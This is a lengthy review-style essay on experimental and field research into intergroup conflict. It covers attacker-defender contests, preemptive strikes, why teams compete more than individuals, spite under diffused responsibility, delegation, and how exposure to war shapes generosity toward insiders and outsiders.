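The Nottingham players could have used punishment to reduce the conflict, by fining teammates who spent too much. They had little material reason to do so, since a heavy spender paid the cost alone while improving the whole group's chance of winning. Heavy spending might still have harmed teammates by provoking the other group to spend more. But in contests between groups without punishment, Abbink and colleagues found no significant evidence that groups responded to what their opponents had spent in the previous round.

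In a feud, a whole group may suffer revenge for one man's attack. Columbus and colleagues point out that a man who raids for private gain or to settle a personal grudge may therefore get a bad reputation at home, as the fiercest Waorani raiders did. According to *When cooperation begets cooperation*, two of those raiders took part in or provoked the vast majority of the raids before their enemies killed them in revenge. Other people's reluctance to live near such men penalizes them for fighting too much, whereas the Turkana penalize cowardice.

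In October 2012, a Turkana raid on the livestock of the neighbouring Samburu in northern Kenya triggered the Baragoi massacre the following month. *From Cattle Raids to Violence*, published by the South African conflict-resolution organisation ACCORD, describes raids between the two peoples as common and often carefully planned.

A community may also want to restrain its raiders but be unable to. *From Raiders to Rustlers* describes the Ngoroko, armed bands of marginalised young Turkana who steal cattle. The Turkana see them as a sign that trust and respect between fathers and sons are eroding. If older men lose their influence over the young, a community may suffer revenge for a raid that its elders would have forbidden.

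## Attack and defence

In a cattle raid, the raiders want to take livestock and the herders want to keep it. The Nottingham and Barcelona contests had no attackers or defenders, because both groups competed for the same prize in the same way. In such a contest, people may contribute because they want to win the prize or because they fear the other group will, and an observer can't tell which from the contribution.

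De Dreu and Gross (2019), in *Revisiting the form and function of conflict*, find the same ambiguity in the prisoner's dilemma, where defecting brings a gain if the other player cooperates and protects against a loss if the other player defects. Other games separate the two reasons. In the game of chicken, defecting is the better choice only if the other player cooperates, so the only reason to defect is gain. In the assurance game, it is the better choice only if the other player defects, so the only reason is protection. De Dreu and Gross combine these in one game, giving the attacker the payoffs of chicken and the defender those of the assurance game.

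### The attacker-defender contest

De Dreu, Gross and colleagues (2016), in *In-Group Defense, Out-Group Aggression, and Coordination Failures in Intergroup Conflict*, studied attack and defence in a contest between groups. They ran it 46 times with six people, divided at random into three attackers and three defenders. Each round, everyone received 20 units and decided how many to contribute to their group's pool. Nobody got contributions back. If the attackers' pool was larger, they took everything the defenders had kept and shared it equally. If the defenders' pool was at least as large, all six people kept what they had not contributed. The instructions used the terms "Group A", "Group B" and "investments" instead of mentioning attack or defence.

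Suppose the attackers contribute 10, 8 and 3 units, a total of 21, and the defenders contribute 6 each, a total of 18. The attackers win the 42 units that the defenders kept, or 14 each, and finish with 24, 26 and 31. The defenders finish with nothing. If each defender had contributed one more unit, the pools would have tied, each defender would have kept 13 units, and the attackers would have finished with 10, 12 and 17.

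Whether the attack succeeds or fails, the attacker who contributes least earns more than the other attackers. A defender who holds back earns more than the other defenders only if the defence succeeds, because all three lose everything if it fails. Defenders therefore have less reason than attackers to rely on their teammates' contributions.

A successful attack makes the attackers richer, so it is not spite under the material definition. The game can help separate greed from fear, but an attacker who hates the other group and one who only wants its money may behave in the same way.

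### Why neither side can settle on an amount

Suppose each group acts as a single player with 60 units. If the defenders contribute nothing, the attackers can take all 60 by contributing 1. The defenders would then want to contribute 1 as well, the attackers would want to contribute 2, and so on. Once the defenders contribute 30, a winning attack costs 31 units and brings in only the 30 the defenders have left, so the attackers would rather contribute nothing. But without an attack, the defenders are wasting their 30 units and would also rather contribute nothing, which makes an attack worthwhile again.

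Whatever amounts the two sides choose, at least one would want to change its contribution. The only equilibrium is therefore mixed, meaning that both sides vary their contributions at random, with probabilities that the opponent cannot exploit. De Dreu and colleagues calculated this equilibrium for six selfish individuals. In it, each attacker contributes nothing 53% of the time, while each defender almost always contributes something, but usually only 1 unit. Attackers win about a third of the rounds. Theory thus predicts a low success rate for attackers even if defenders feel no special loyalty to one another.

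### What attackers and defenders did

The table compares average contributions per person with two predictions. One assumes that each person decides alone, and the other assumes that each group acts as one player.

| | Attacker's contribution | Defender's contribution | Rounds won by attackers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 7.7 | 10.6 | 22.5% |
| Predicted for individuals | 3.4 | 3.3 | 32% |
| Predicted for unified groups | 5.4 | 7.3 | 38% |

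De Dreu and colleagues conclude that attackers contributed less than the equilibrium amount and defenders slightly more. However, the predictions they used, 10.15 and 9.77, appear to be totals for three people, since the probabilities they list imply averages of only 3.4 and 3.3 per person. If so, both sides overspent, as groups do in symmetric contests. A later attacker-defender experiment, *Environmental stress increases out-group aggression and intergroup conflict in humans*, also found that both sides contributed more than the theoretical prediction. Attackers raised their contributions from 7.8 to 11.0 when their environment became unpredictable, a larger increase than the change in expected payoffs could explain.

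Defenders clearly contributed more than attackers in both of De Dreu and colleagues' experiments. This could be because people generally dislike losing money more than they like gaining it. But selfish groups that acted as one player would also spend more on defence than on attack, so the difference does not prove that defenders were more loyal or more afraid.

Attackers were less well coordinated than defenders. Between 23% and 31% of attackers contributed nothing in ordinary rounds, while very few defenders did. Some of this unevenness is expected, because selfish attackers would contribute nothing about half the time. But when one member attacks while another stays out, the first member's contribution is probably wasted.

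In the first experiment, members could punish teammates in half of the rounds, at the usual rate of one to three. This cut the share of attackers who contributed nothing from 23% to 13% and raised attackers' contributions (p = 0.046), but did not significantly change defenders' contributions. Attackers still won only about 24% of the rounds, and their average earnings fell from 15.3 to 14.2 units, even before subtracting the cost of punishment. Punishment mainly made attacks more expensive, whereas in the Nottingham contest it had driven up spending between evenly matched groups.

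The second experiment tested a simple form of leadership. In half of the rounds, one randomly chosen member of each group decided first, and the other two followed in turn, each seeing the earlier choices. Attackers' success rose from 20% to 35% (p = 0.023), although contributions did not change significantly. Seeing earlier choices let attackers coordinate on either attacking or saving their money. Defenders' coordination hardly changed. Across the two experiments, attackers whose contributions were more alike won more often, but the correlation was only 0.30, so much also depended on the defenders.

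Participants had little money at stake, earning an average of €3.62 on top of a €10 fee. The laboratory's rules also required equal rewards for both groups. If participants knew this, they had less reason to treat the contest as real.

### A theory of attack and defence

De Dreu and Gross base a general theory on the observation that defenders do best by matching their opponents, while attackers do best by doing the opposite of what defenders do. An attacker should strike when the defence is weak and save its resources when the defence is strong. Attack therefore takes more planning, and overconfidence or a feeling of superiority may help people accept the risk. Defenders benefit from vigilance, even if it sometimes leads them to see hostility where there is none.

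Experiments with individuals give the theory some support. Attackers took longer to decide than defenders, and attackers who struck after periods of weak defence earned more. People who cared more about others invested less in attack, but concern for others was unrelated to how much they invested in defence. This suggests that people can spend heavily on defence without ill will.

De Dreu and Gross argue that a shared threat unites groups of defenders almost automatically, while groups of attackers need leaders, rituals or punishment. In one of the group experiments, defenders identified with their group more than attackers did, and they identified more strongly the more their opponents spent on attack (r = 0.62). Among attackers, stronger identification went with lower contributions (r = −0.42). With only 24 groups on each side, these correlations are imprecise, but the second is the opposite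 of what we would expect if devotion to the group drove people to attack outsiders. De Dreu and Gross suggest that people may have distanced themselves from groups that kept losing.

They also point to attackers' low success rates outside the laboratory. In the historical data that De Dreu and colleagues analysed, states that wanted to change the status quo failed in 1,057 disputes and achieved a victory or compromise in 239. But 985 of those failures were stalemates. Attackers won 163 disputes outright and defenders won 72. A stalemate can reasonably count as a success for a state that only wants to keep what it has, but the high failure rate does not show that attackers usually lose the fighting.

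### What the critics object to

In one of several commentaries published with De Dreu and Gross's article, the anthropologists Buckner and Glowacki dispute the claim that attackers usually fail. They cite data on 238 deadly incidents, such as raids, duels and murders, in traditional South American societies. An attacker died in only five. Raiders choose the time and place and can turn back if they have lost surprise, whereas attackers in the laboratory have to commit their money without knowing how strong the defence is. Defenders caught in an ambush may also run away, which the game does not allow.

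Other critics question whether attack is harder to organise than defence. Fog points out that defenders also have an incentive to let others do the fighting, and that nobody can tell which side has the bigger problem without measuring what each stands to gain and lose. Hüffmeier and Mazei cite prisoner's dilemma experiments in which groups could also withdraw for a safe, middling payoff, but chose to compete at least as often. Withdrawing is closer to avoiding a fight than to paying for defence, so these experiments test a slightly different claim.

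Other objections concern motives. Andrews and colleagues argue that threatened groups often feel anger, which makes people confront an enemy instead of avoiding one. If they are right, a defender may want to hurt the attackers as well as stop them. Sheremeta considers spiteful attackers realistic and expects them to escalate conflicts. Mifune and Simunovic suggest having people play against members of their own group as well as outsiders. Without that comparison, the contest can't show whether people treat opponents worse for being outsiders.

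### Striking first

People sometimes attack because they are afraid. Simunovic, Mifune and Yamagishi (2013), in *Preemptive strike*, studied this with a game in which nobody can profit from an attack. Two players each have some money, and at any moment either can pay a small amount to inflict a larger loss on the other. Whoever attacks first also removes the other's ability to attack. If neither player attacks, both keep all their money.

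Suppose each player has €10, and a strike costs €1 and takes €6 from the opponent. A player who strikes first keeps €9. If *p* is the probability that the opponent will strike, a player who waits keeps an average of 10 − 6*p* euros, which is less than €9 when *p* is above one-sixth. A selfish player will therefore strike on a slight suspicion, although two players who trusted each other would both wait and be better off.

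Simunovic and colleagues found that a substantial share of participants struck first, and did so about as often against members of their own minimal group as against members of the other one. Mifune, Simunovic and Yamagishi (2017), in *Intergroup Biases in Fear-induced Aggression*, repeated the test with 176 people. They concluded that fear promoted attacks and spite did not, and again found no difference between insiders and outsiders. Greed cannot explain the strikes, because striking earned no money, and outgroup spite cannot easily explain them, because people struck insiders just as often. Participants seem to have feared anyone who could hurt them, though real enemies might well frighten people more than strangers assigned to another group.

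Fear does not always lead to an attack. Mifune and Simunovic note in their commentary that striking was not the most common choice in this game, whether between individuals or between groups of three. *Preemptive Strikes or not* (Song, 2023) used a group version in which a potential threat made people feel intense fear and hope. In the first of its three experiments, the threat did not change how often people struck.

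Böhm, Rusch and Gürerk (2016), in *What Makes People Go to War?*, tested the role of fear in conflict between groups by removing the outgroup's ability to attack. They conclude that defensive intentions lead people to retaliate and to attack pre-emptively. If greed or spite were the main motive, a defenceless outgroup should have been the most attractive target, because attacking it carried no risk.

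Other experiments show that fear is not the only cause. In an experiment by Cacault and colleagues, students spent about a fifth of their money on projects that harmed people who could not respond. Removing the threat reduced harm by only about a quarter in a study by Columbus and colleagues. But the prospect of gain does not reliably produce aggression. In the experiment reported in *Null results for the steal-framing effect on out-group aggression*, adding a cue that attacking the outgroup would benefit the ingroup had no detectable effect.

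### When the roles are unclear

Some defenders spend more than they need to. In De Dreu and colleagues' experiments, the average defending group contributed 32 units and the average attacking group 23. A defence of 30 would deter a unified attacker who could see it, but the attackers had to decide without seeing it, so defenders may have been guarding against an unusually large attack. Contributing more than necessary was wasteful but not spiteful, because it took nothing from the attackers. It is harder to judge defenders who expect to lose and contribute everything to leave the attackers nothing to take. They may be acting out of hostility, but they would have lost the money anyway, so harming the attackers costs them nothing.

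Attackers may also believe that they are defending themselves. De Dreu and Gross give the example of the Gleiwitz incident of 1939, in which members of the SS disguised as Poles staged an attack on their own side. Hitler then presented the invasion of Poland as a response. The organisers wanted territory, but a German who believed the story could have supported the same invasion out of fear. Researchers cannot distinguish these motives by the payoffs alone. They can remove the threat and see who still attacks, but only if participants know and believe that it is gone. Otherwise some will still attack out of fear.

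Sometimes each side sees the other as the aggressor. In their commentary on De Dreu and Gross, Rusch and Böhm argue that this is common in long conflicts, where attacks and counterattacks alternate and most weapons can be used for both attack and defence. Leaders also have reason to claim the defender's role, because it wins support at home and sympathy abroad. Another commentator, Halevy, cites research on the nuclear arms race of the 1980s, when decision-makers thought their own side was playing the assurance game and the other side was playing chicken.

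Two sides that don't want to attack may still do so because each wrongly suspects the other. In the example with €10, both players would try to strike first if each thought there was a one-in-five chance of an attack. To an observer, they would look just like two players who wanted to hurt each other. The observer could tell the difference if one player could prove that it had given up its ability to strike, because a frightened opponent would then have no reason to attack, while a spiteful one could attack without risk.

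## Teams and representatives deciding for a group

In most of the contests described so far, each group member decided separately how much to contribute. A war cabinet or company board, by contrast, makes one decision for everybody, and a negotiator can commit thousands of people who take no part in the talks. Articles on "group behaviour" often cover all these cases, but belonging to a group, deciding jointly and deciding on other people's behalf may have different effects.

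The Swiss officer candidates belonged to platoons, but each man made his own choice. Team members have to agree on one choice, so they can correct each other's mistakes and also talk each other into things. A representative has nobody to correct them, but may have to explain the decision to the group afterwards.

### Why teams compete more than individuals

Two groups playing a prisoner's dilemma usually compete more than two individuals do. Psychologists call this the interindividual-intergroup discontinuity effect. Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues (2003), in *Beyond the Group Mind*, reviewed 130 comparisons and found that the gap is larger under four conditions:

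- The members of a group make one joint decision instead of deciding separately.
- The participants can communicate freely.
- The conflict of interest between the two sides is severe.
- The opponent chooses freely, or the experimenter makes it cooperate, instead of making it repay each move in kind.

The last condition suggests that teams respond to incentives. A team can keep exploiting an opponent that always cooperates, but defecting soon stops being profitable against one that defects in return.

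*Are Groups more Rational than Individuals?* (Kugler, Kausel and Kocher, 2012) describes three explanations of the effect. One is greed, since members can encourage each other to make a choice that each might be ashamed to make alone. Another is fear, because people expect groups to be greedier than individuals, so they defect to protect themselves. The third is that outsiders cannot tell which member was responsible for a selfish choice, so nobody has to answer for it.

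Garza, Becker and Kugler tested greed with the game of chicken and fear with the assurance game. Groups competed more than individuals by similar amounts in both games, and the gap was significantly larger in the prisoner's dilemma, which combines the two motives. Winquist and Larson (2004, *Source of the discontinuity effect*) found that people compete more both when they are in a group and when they face one, but the evidence was stronger for being in a group. Distrust of other groups therefore probably does not fully explain why groups compete more.

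### Teams that pursue their own interest better

Game theory also predicts that selfish players will defect, so the discontinuity effect may only show that teams are better at making money. In *Groups Make Better Self-Interested Decisions*, Charness and Sutter (2012) conclude that teams are more likely than individuals to choose as standard game theory predicts. Kugler and colleagues found the same in most of the experiments they reviewed. For example, teams offered less than individuals in the ultimatum game and sent less money in the trust game.

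Some of this comes from better reasoning rather than greed. In the guessing game, each player picks a number from 0 to 100, and whoever comes closest to two-thirds of the average wins a prize. If everyone picked at random, the average would be 50 and the best choice about 33. But if everyone works that out and picks 33, the best choice is 22, and repeating this reasoning leads to zero. Teams and individuals chose similar numbers in the first round, but teams then moved towards zero faster. Selfishness cannot explain the difference, because every player wants to win the prize.

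Teams also seem to waste less in contests. Sheremeta and Zhang found that teams overspent less than individuals in a Tullock contest, whereas groups whose members decide separately overspend more. Having several people on each side therefore does not by itself make a contest more wasteful. But teams do not always act more rationally than individuals, since in one auction experiment they were more likely to pay more than the item was worth.

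Pursuing one's own interest better can also leave everyone poorer, as when two teams both defect in a prisoner's dilemma.

### Where the two explanations part

Unlike the prisoner's dilemma, the money-burning game can show whether a team is selfish or hostile. *Nastiness in Groups* (Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues, 2024) used both games with the same students. In the prisoner's dilemma, each player started with €8 and could take €4 from the other to gain €2. In the money-burning game, each started with €10 and could pay €0.50 to destroy €5 of the other's money.

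Suppose a player puts a weight of 1 on their own money and *w* on the other player's. Taking the €4 is worthwhile if 2 − 4*w* is positive, so *w* must be below 0.5. Destroying the €5 is worthwhile only if −0.5 − 5*w* is positive, so *w* must be below −0.1.

| Weight on the other player's money (*w*) | Takes €4 to gain €2 | Pays €0.50 to destroy €5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 (kind) | No | No |
| 0 (selfish) | Yes | No |
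| −0.2 (spiteful) | Yes | Yes |

If joint decisions make people more selfish, *w* moves towards zero whether it starts positive or negative, so teams should defect more but burn less. If they make people more hostile, teams should defect more and burn more.

An earlier experiment by Bosman, Hennig-Schmidt and van Winden found no difference between individuals and teams, so it did not support the prediction that teams burn less. It used the power-to-take game, in which one player claims a share of another's money and the victim can destroy some or all of that money before the first player collects. Individuals typically destroyed most of their money when the other player claimed 80% or more. However, these victims had a grievance, so the result concerns revenge rather than unprovoked harm.

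### Burning money under cover of a group

The main experiment by Bauer and colleagues involved 795 students in eastern Slovakia. Some decided alone. Others were "hidden members", each matched with two anonymous students from another session. The experimenters picked one of the three members' decisions at random and applied it to the whole group, and the members never learned whose it was. A third set, the "observed members", followed the same rule but sat next to their group and knew the others would see their choices. Afterwards, all the students formed teams of three and had four minutes to agree on a joint decision, which they had not known about beforehand.

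The students stated what they would do if the other side left their money alone, if it destroyed some, and if they did not know which it had done. The table shows how often they chose to destroy money.

| Who decided | When the other side had done no harm | Average over all three choices |
|---|---|---|
| A student alone | 4% | 20% |
| A hidden member | 13% | 27% |
| An observed member | 7% | 24% |
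| A team | 2% | 16% |

Hidden members were about three times as likely as students deciding alone to pay to hurt someone who had done nothing to them, and teams were the least likely. In the prisoner's dilemma, however, 55% of teams defected against a cooperator, compared with 46% of hidden members. The economists' explanation predicts this combination of more defection and less unprovoked harm in teams.

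The evidence is weaker when we compare teams with students who decided alone. The drop from 4% to 2% was not significant, and the drop from 20% to 16% was only marginally significant. The team decision always came last, so practice may have affected it. The experiment provides good evidence that joint decisions do not make people more spiteful, but little evidence that they make people less spiteful than when they decide alone.

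Part of the difference between teams and hidden members is arithmetic. If each member has a 13% chance of wanting to destroy money, at least two members of a three-person team will want to only about 5% of the time. Discussion also seems to have reduced destruction. Of the few teams in which most members had initially chosen to destroy money, 89% agreed not to, while only 2% of teams with a peaceful majority switched to destruction.

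Discussion can have the opposite effect when harm is profitable. Wildschut, van Horen and Hart (2015), in *Accountability Accentuates Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity by Enforcing Parochialism*, describe an earlier prisoner's dilemma experiment with teams of three. Teams competed in 91% of cases when two members initially wanted to compete, but cooperated in only 48% when two initially wanted to cooperate. A lone competitive member could therefore often win over two cooperative ones, presumably because it is easier to argue for earning more than for paying to make the other group poorer.

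### Whether the cause is diffused responsibility

Bauer and colleagues attribute the hidden members' behaviour to diffused responsibility. People who would feel ashamed to hurt a stranger may feel less ashamed when two others could equally have caused the harm. Destruction was lower when members could see each other's choices, and lower still when anyone who wanted to destroy had to argue for it openly.

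The researchers also considered other explanations. Hidden members were probably not trying to please their group, because 46% of them expected both other members to be peaceful and only 7% expected both to be destructive. Loyalty to an ingroup is also unlikely to be the main cause, because hidden members did more harm than observed members even though only the observed members had met their group. Revenge does not explain the increase either, because the increase was largest when the other side had done nothing.

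The cost of destruction may also have mattered. Each member's choice counted only one time in three, so the expected cost of choosing destruction fell from 50 cents to about 17. The expected damage fell in proportion, so someone who cared only about results would not have changed their choice. But someone who enjoyed choosing destruction, whatever the result, could do so at a third of the expected cost. This cannot explain the difference between hidden and observed members, who faced the same odds.

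A second experiment, with 4,243 Slovak adults, compared people who decided alone with hidden members. The rate of unprovoked destruction was 13% among those who decided alone and 21% among hidden members, and the rate of defection against a cooperator was 23% and 34%, respectively. Hidden members destroyed more in all 26 demographic subgroups, and the difference was significant in 23. Assignment was not fully random because of a misunderstanding with the survey company, but the two samples looked similar on all 33 characteristics the researchers checked.

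In a third experiment, with 3,349 adults, participants could also pay to give a stranger money, and the stranger could do nothing to them. When destroying the stranger's money was costly, 3.3% of individuals and 5.2% of hidden members did it (p = 0.050). When it was free, the increase from individuals to hidden members was smaller and not significant, but the estimate was too imprecise to rule out an increase as large as the one in the costly condition.

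These rates are far below the 13% and 21% in the second experiment, so the usual money-burning game may exaggerate how spiteful people are. The option to give does not seem to be the main reason for the lower rates. In a follow-up with 808 people deciding alone, destruction was about as rare without that option (4%) as with it (3.2%). The stranger was passive in both versions, whereas the other person in the usual game can hurt participants, who may therefore treat that person as an opponent.

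Two pilot experiments with 2,309 adolescents in Slovakia and Uganda also found more destruction in a group setting, bringing the total to more than ten thousand people. In *Anti-social Behavior in Groups*, an earlier paper on the pilots, Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues point out that destroying others' money improves a group's relative position, so some participants may mainly have wanted to be ahead. The harm still counts as spite, but not necessarily as outgroup spite, because the victims were anonymous strangers and the experiments did not compare how participants treated them with how they treated members of their own group.

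### Representatives who answer to their group

Whether making people answerable for their choices reduces competition depends on whom they answer to. Wildschut and colleagues tested this with female students at the University of Southampton, who sat in separate cubicles and played a single prisoner's dilemma against someone across the room. Before choosing, the two players talked for a minute by video. Some students played for themselves, and others played as members of a group of three that would supposedly share its earnings equally. Half of each set expected to meet the two students on their own side afterwards to discuss their choices, and the rest knew that their choices would stay private. The table shows how often the students chose to compete.

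| | Expected to discuss the choice | Choice stayed private |
|---|---|---|
| Played for themselves | 14% | 17% |
| Played as a group member | 50% | 26% |

When choices were private, individuals and group members did not differ significantly. Accountability nearly doubled competition by group members but had no significant effect on individuals. Narrow self-interest does not explain this well, because a group member would keep only a third of any extra money she won. Group members were more likely to compete if they thought the other members wanted them to, but this effect was significant only when they expected to face those members.

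Earning more than the other person also mattered more to group members than to individuals. That motive could lead to money burning as well as defection, so the economists' explanation may not fully account for how people act for a group. But even accountable group members rated this motive only about 3 out of 7 in importance on average, and they rated equal earnings much higher.

The Slovak students did less harm when their group was watching, while the Southampton students competed more. Both results fit the idea that accountable people do what they think their group wants. About half of the accountable group members in Southampton thought the others wanted them to compete, whereas few Slovak students expected their group to favour destroying money. If so, observation should also have raised defection in the Slovak prisoner's dilemma, but it did not, perhaps because the students did not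 expect to discuss their choices.

Representatives with real authority over a decision behave similarly. *Reduction of Interindividual-Intergroup Discontinuity* (Pinter, Insko and colleagues, 2007) found that leaders accountable to their group competed more than individuals, but unaccountable leaders who were prone to guilt did not. In bargaining experiments that Wildschut and colleagues review, accountable representatives made fewer concessions and reached fewer agreements. The effect may depend on culture, since Gelfand and Realo found that accountability made negotiators with strongly collectivist values more cooperative.

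### Delegating to avoid blame

People who appoint a representative may also find it easier to accept harm they would not do themselves. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber studied this in *Self-Interest through Delegation* (2010), using a version of the dictator game in which principals either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, and often almost nothing. Principals could get a selfish division without asking for one, by continuing to hire an agent who delivered it. The agents could tell themselves they were doing what their employer wanted.

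In a conflict between groups, delegation could therefore weaken the restraint of both the members, who do not carry out the harm themselves, and the representative, who does it in their name. But the principals in this experiment gained whatever the recipients lost, and the recipients did not belong to a rival group. The experiments on accountable representatives also used games in which competing could be profitable. Together, the experiments show that acting through or for other people can increase profitable harm, but they do not show that it increases spite.

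The Slovak hidden members come closest to filling this gap, since each made a choice that might bind two other people and brought no gain. However, they were both deciding for others and hidden among them, so the experiment cannot show which made them more destructive. Researchers could separate these causes by letting one known representative burn money on a group's behalf, with victims from the ingroup, an outgroup or neither. If destruction rose even when everyone knew who had decided, hiding in a group could not be the only cause.

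## People who have lived through war or ethnic hostility

Most of the participants described so far had never suffered violence from the group they played against. Choi and Bowles's model is usually read as describing genetic evolution, but Böhm and colleagues point out that it could also describe how preferences change within a lifetime or over a few generations. If so, conflict should make people more altruistic and more parochial. Researchers test this by running standard games in places where a war harmed some people more than others.

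### Why exposure has to be close to random

Comparing people who suffered more with people who suffered less can mislead. Cooperative people may be more likely to join a village defence force and get hurt, and attackers may target leading families. Uncooperative people may be more likely to die, or to leave and never return. In each case, the victims who remain would look unusually cooperative even if the war had not changed anyone.

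*Can War Foster Cooperation?* (Bauer, Blattman and colleagues, 2016), a review of this research, describes several partial remedies. Researchers can compare neighbours within one village, adjust for what they know about each household before the war, or look separately at people whom attackers had little reason to target, such as young children. In northern Uganda, where a rebel army had abducted tens of thousands of young people, Blattman started from a sample of the prewar population, traced the survivors and tried to account for the dead. None of these methods shows how a war changes a society as a whole. For example, a comparison between neighbours will miss an increase in cooperation that is shared by everyone in the village.

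### Georgia and Sierra Leone

Bauer, Cassar and colleagues (2014), in *War's Enduring Effects on the Development of Egalitarian Motivations and In-Group Biases*, chose two wars that had struck people more or less indiscriminately. In Georgia, they tested 543 children aged 3 to 12, six months after the week-long war with Russia in 2008. Soldiers who did not know the local population had mostly used aircraft, artillery and tanks, and civilians had not fled in advance. In Sierra Leone, they tested 586 adults eight years after the civil war of 1991–2002. Armed groups had attacked villagers directly, but large household surveys showed no sign that they chose victims by ethnicity, religion or education.

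In the Sharing Game, Sierra Leoneans chose either 10 tokens each for themselves and an anonymous partner, or 15 for themselves and 5 for the partner. In the Envy Game, they chose either 10 each, or 13 for themselves and 16 for the partner. The Georgian children made similar choices about small prizes. Insiders came from the participant's own class or village, and outsiders from another Georgian school or a distant village. A Sierra Leonean who shared equally gave up about half a day's average income, while a Georgian child gave up only something like a sweet or a pencil.

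The table shows how often participants chose the equal split. It covers Georgian children aged 7 to 12 and Sierra Leoneans who were 7 to 20 during the war. The first figure in each cell is for the least affected participants, and the second is for the most affected, meaning Georgian children whose families were still displaced and Sierra Leoneans whose households had suffered both a death and an injury.

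| Game | With an insider | With an outsider |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing, Georgia | 49% → 68% | 51% → 32% |
| Sharing, Sierra Leone | 32% → 57% | No clear change |
| Envy, Georgia | 25% → 58% | 43% → 32% |
| Envy, Sierra Leone | 16% → 43% | 36% → 18% |

In the Sharing Game, the most affected participants were more generous to insiders. The Georgian children were also less generous to outsiders, but this drop could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

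The Envy Game is harder to interpret. A Sierra Leonean who chose the equal split gave up 3 tokens to make the partner 6 tokens poorer, which is spite under the material definition. Yet the most affected participants did this more often to insiders and, if anything, less often to outsiders. Bauer and colleagues think these participants wanted equality within the group, perhaps to keep the peace. One Georgian girl said that people sometimes fight when one has more than the other. The share of Georgian children who chose equality with a classmate in both games rose from 9% to 34%, but the share who chose whatever left the classmate with least also rose, from 16% to 24%.

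The researchers conclude that war has lasting effects mainly on people who experience it between the ages of about 7 and 20. They found no effect on Georgian children under 7. Among Sierra Leoneans who were over 20 during the war, the most affected chose equality with insiders 17 percentage points more often than the least affected in the Sharing Game and 4 points more often in the Envy Game. Among those who were younger, the differences were 26 and 31 points.

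The limits of this age window are uncertain. The lower limit comes only from Georgia and the upper one only from Sierra Leone, where a cut-off of 21 fits almost as well. The youngest children's accounts of what had happened to them matched their teachers' less closely, which may have hidden an effect.

### More loyalty, but little sign of more hostility

Bauer and colleagues reanalysed the original data from 16 studies of war. People who had experienced more violence were slightly more cooperative overall, by 0.07 to 0.08 standard deviations on an index that included voting and membership of local groups. The effect was about 0.25 standard deviations in games with insiders, but only 0.04 and not significant in games with outsiders. War therefore seems to make people more generous to their own group without making them more hostile to others.

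The evidence on outsiders is limited to four estimates, however, and in most studies the outsiders did not belong to the enemy group. A Georgian child may hate Russian soldiers but have nothing against pupils at another Georgian school. In a study of young street footballers in Sierra Leone, those who had experienced more violence gave more to teammates but not to opponents. They were also more likely to receive a yellow or red card, which may reflect hostility or just a stronger wish to win.

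Tajikistan was an exception. Neighbours had fought each other in its civil war, so a partner from the same village might have been on the other side. People who had experienced more violence trusted partners from their own village less, especially where the opposing sides lived close together. They may simply have been protecting themselves, since a trusting player can lose money.

Two field experiments with Catholics and Protestants in Northern Ireland also cast doubt on the idea that conflict reliably makes people more loyal to their own side. Silva and Mace (2014), in *Cooperation and conflict*, found that conflict was associated with smaller donations to the other community's schools and fewer returns of lost letters addressed to that community, but found no evidence that it affected help for people's own side. Silva and Mace (2015), in *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, measured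 donations before, during and after riots in Belfast. Conflict was associated with smaller donations to a neutral charity and to both communities' schools.

Neither experiment is among the 23 papers in the review. Researchers who find no effect may be less likely to publish, which would make the average effect look too large. The review includes unpublished papers, which reduces this problem but cannot eliminate it. Its authors also wrote or co-wrote five of the 16 studies they reanalysed.

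One possible explanation for the greater generosity to insiders is that war destroys savings, so people invest in neighbours who could help them later. According to the review, this is probably not the whole explanation, because the effect appears in anonymous games and lasts for years. Also, in a randomised trial in Sierra Leone, aid raised incomes without making villagers more cooperative. The review argues that violence more likely changes people's preferences or makes them follow local norms more closely.

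Victims of crime also tend to become more cooperative, so the effect may not require an enemy group. *Do Crises Increase Parochial Behavior?* (2026) compares donations to local and non-local charities during the Covid pandemic. It attributes parochial giving to real or perceived need, based on when that giving occurred. People who give locally because they see need around them are not necessarily hostile to anyone else.

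### Punishment during a war

Gneezy and Fessler studied punishment and reward at a Tel Aviv retirement community about nine months before the 34-day war between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006, during the war, and a year after it. They had planned to study the effects of a terrorist attack, but the war broke out first. According to *War's Cost*, a Live Science news report on the experiment, about 12% of responders in the ultimatum game rejected an offer of 30% of the money in peacetime, compared with 40% during the war.

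In the trust game, responders in peacetime returned about the same proportion regardless of how much the sender had passed on. During the war, they returned about a quarter of the tripled amount after a transfer of a few dollars but half after a transfer of the full $50. They therefore became more willing to pay both to punish unfairness and to reward trust. Neither game included an outgroup, so the results show stricter enforcement of fairness but not hostility to outsiders.

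All the participants were in a country at war, so there was no unaffected group to compare them with. Other changes that summer could explain the increase, and so could differences between participants, because Gneezy and Fessler recruited new volunteers when they returned. A long-term trend is an unlikely explanation, because behaviour was back to its earlier level a year later. But the review lists only 50 participants, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

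### Enemies and neutral neighbours

Researchers need both an enemy and a neutral outgroup to tell whether people treat enemies worse than other outsiders. Doğan, Glowacki and Rusch studied 192 men from three groups in south-western Ethiopia (*Ingroup Love Drives Ingroup Bias Within Natural Groups*, University of Cologne working paper). Two of the groups, the Nyangatom and the Daasanach, are herders with a long history of deadly raids on each other. The third, known as Highlanders, were mostly recent arrivals from other parts of Ethiopia and had neutral relations with both.

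In each game, three players started with 10 tokens apiece, and two of them decided whether to take the third player's tokens. If both agreed, they gained 5 each and the victim was left with nothing. Otherwise, everyone kept their 10. Each man made four choices, one for each combination of insider or outsider as the other decision-maker and as the victim. The outsiders were enemies for some men and neutral for others.

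The men chose to take from outsiders 96.6% of the time and from insiders 40.1% of the time. Taking was profitable, so it was not spite. Doğan and colleagues attribute the difference to concern for insiders and found that enmity had no effect. But almost everyone took even from neutral outsiders, which left hardly any room to treat enemies worse, so the game cannot show whether the men hated their enemies.

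There was more room for a difference when the men could join an outsider in taking from an insider. Of the men, 36.5% did so with an enemy and 30.2% with a neutral outsider, but the difference was not significant. A man who hated his enemies should have been reluctant to enrich one, especially at the expense of his own people.

This comparison may be misleading because half of the men who faced neutral outsiders were Highlanders, whose ties to one another are weak. At least 31 of the 48 Highlanders would join one insider in taking from another. The overall rates imply that at most 11 (23%) of the 48 herders who faced neutral outsiders would do the same, compared with half of those who faced enemies. Facing an enemy therefore does not seem to have made the herders more protective of their own people, though differences between the Nyangatom and the Daasanach might explain the gap.

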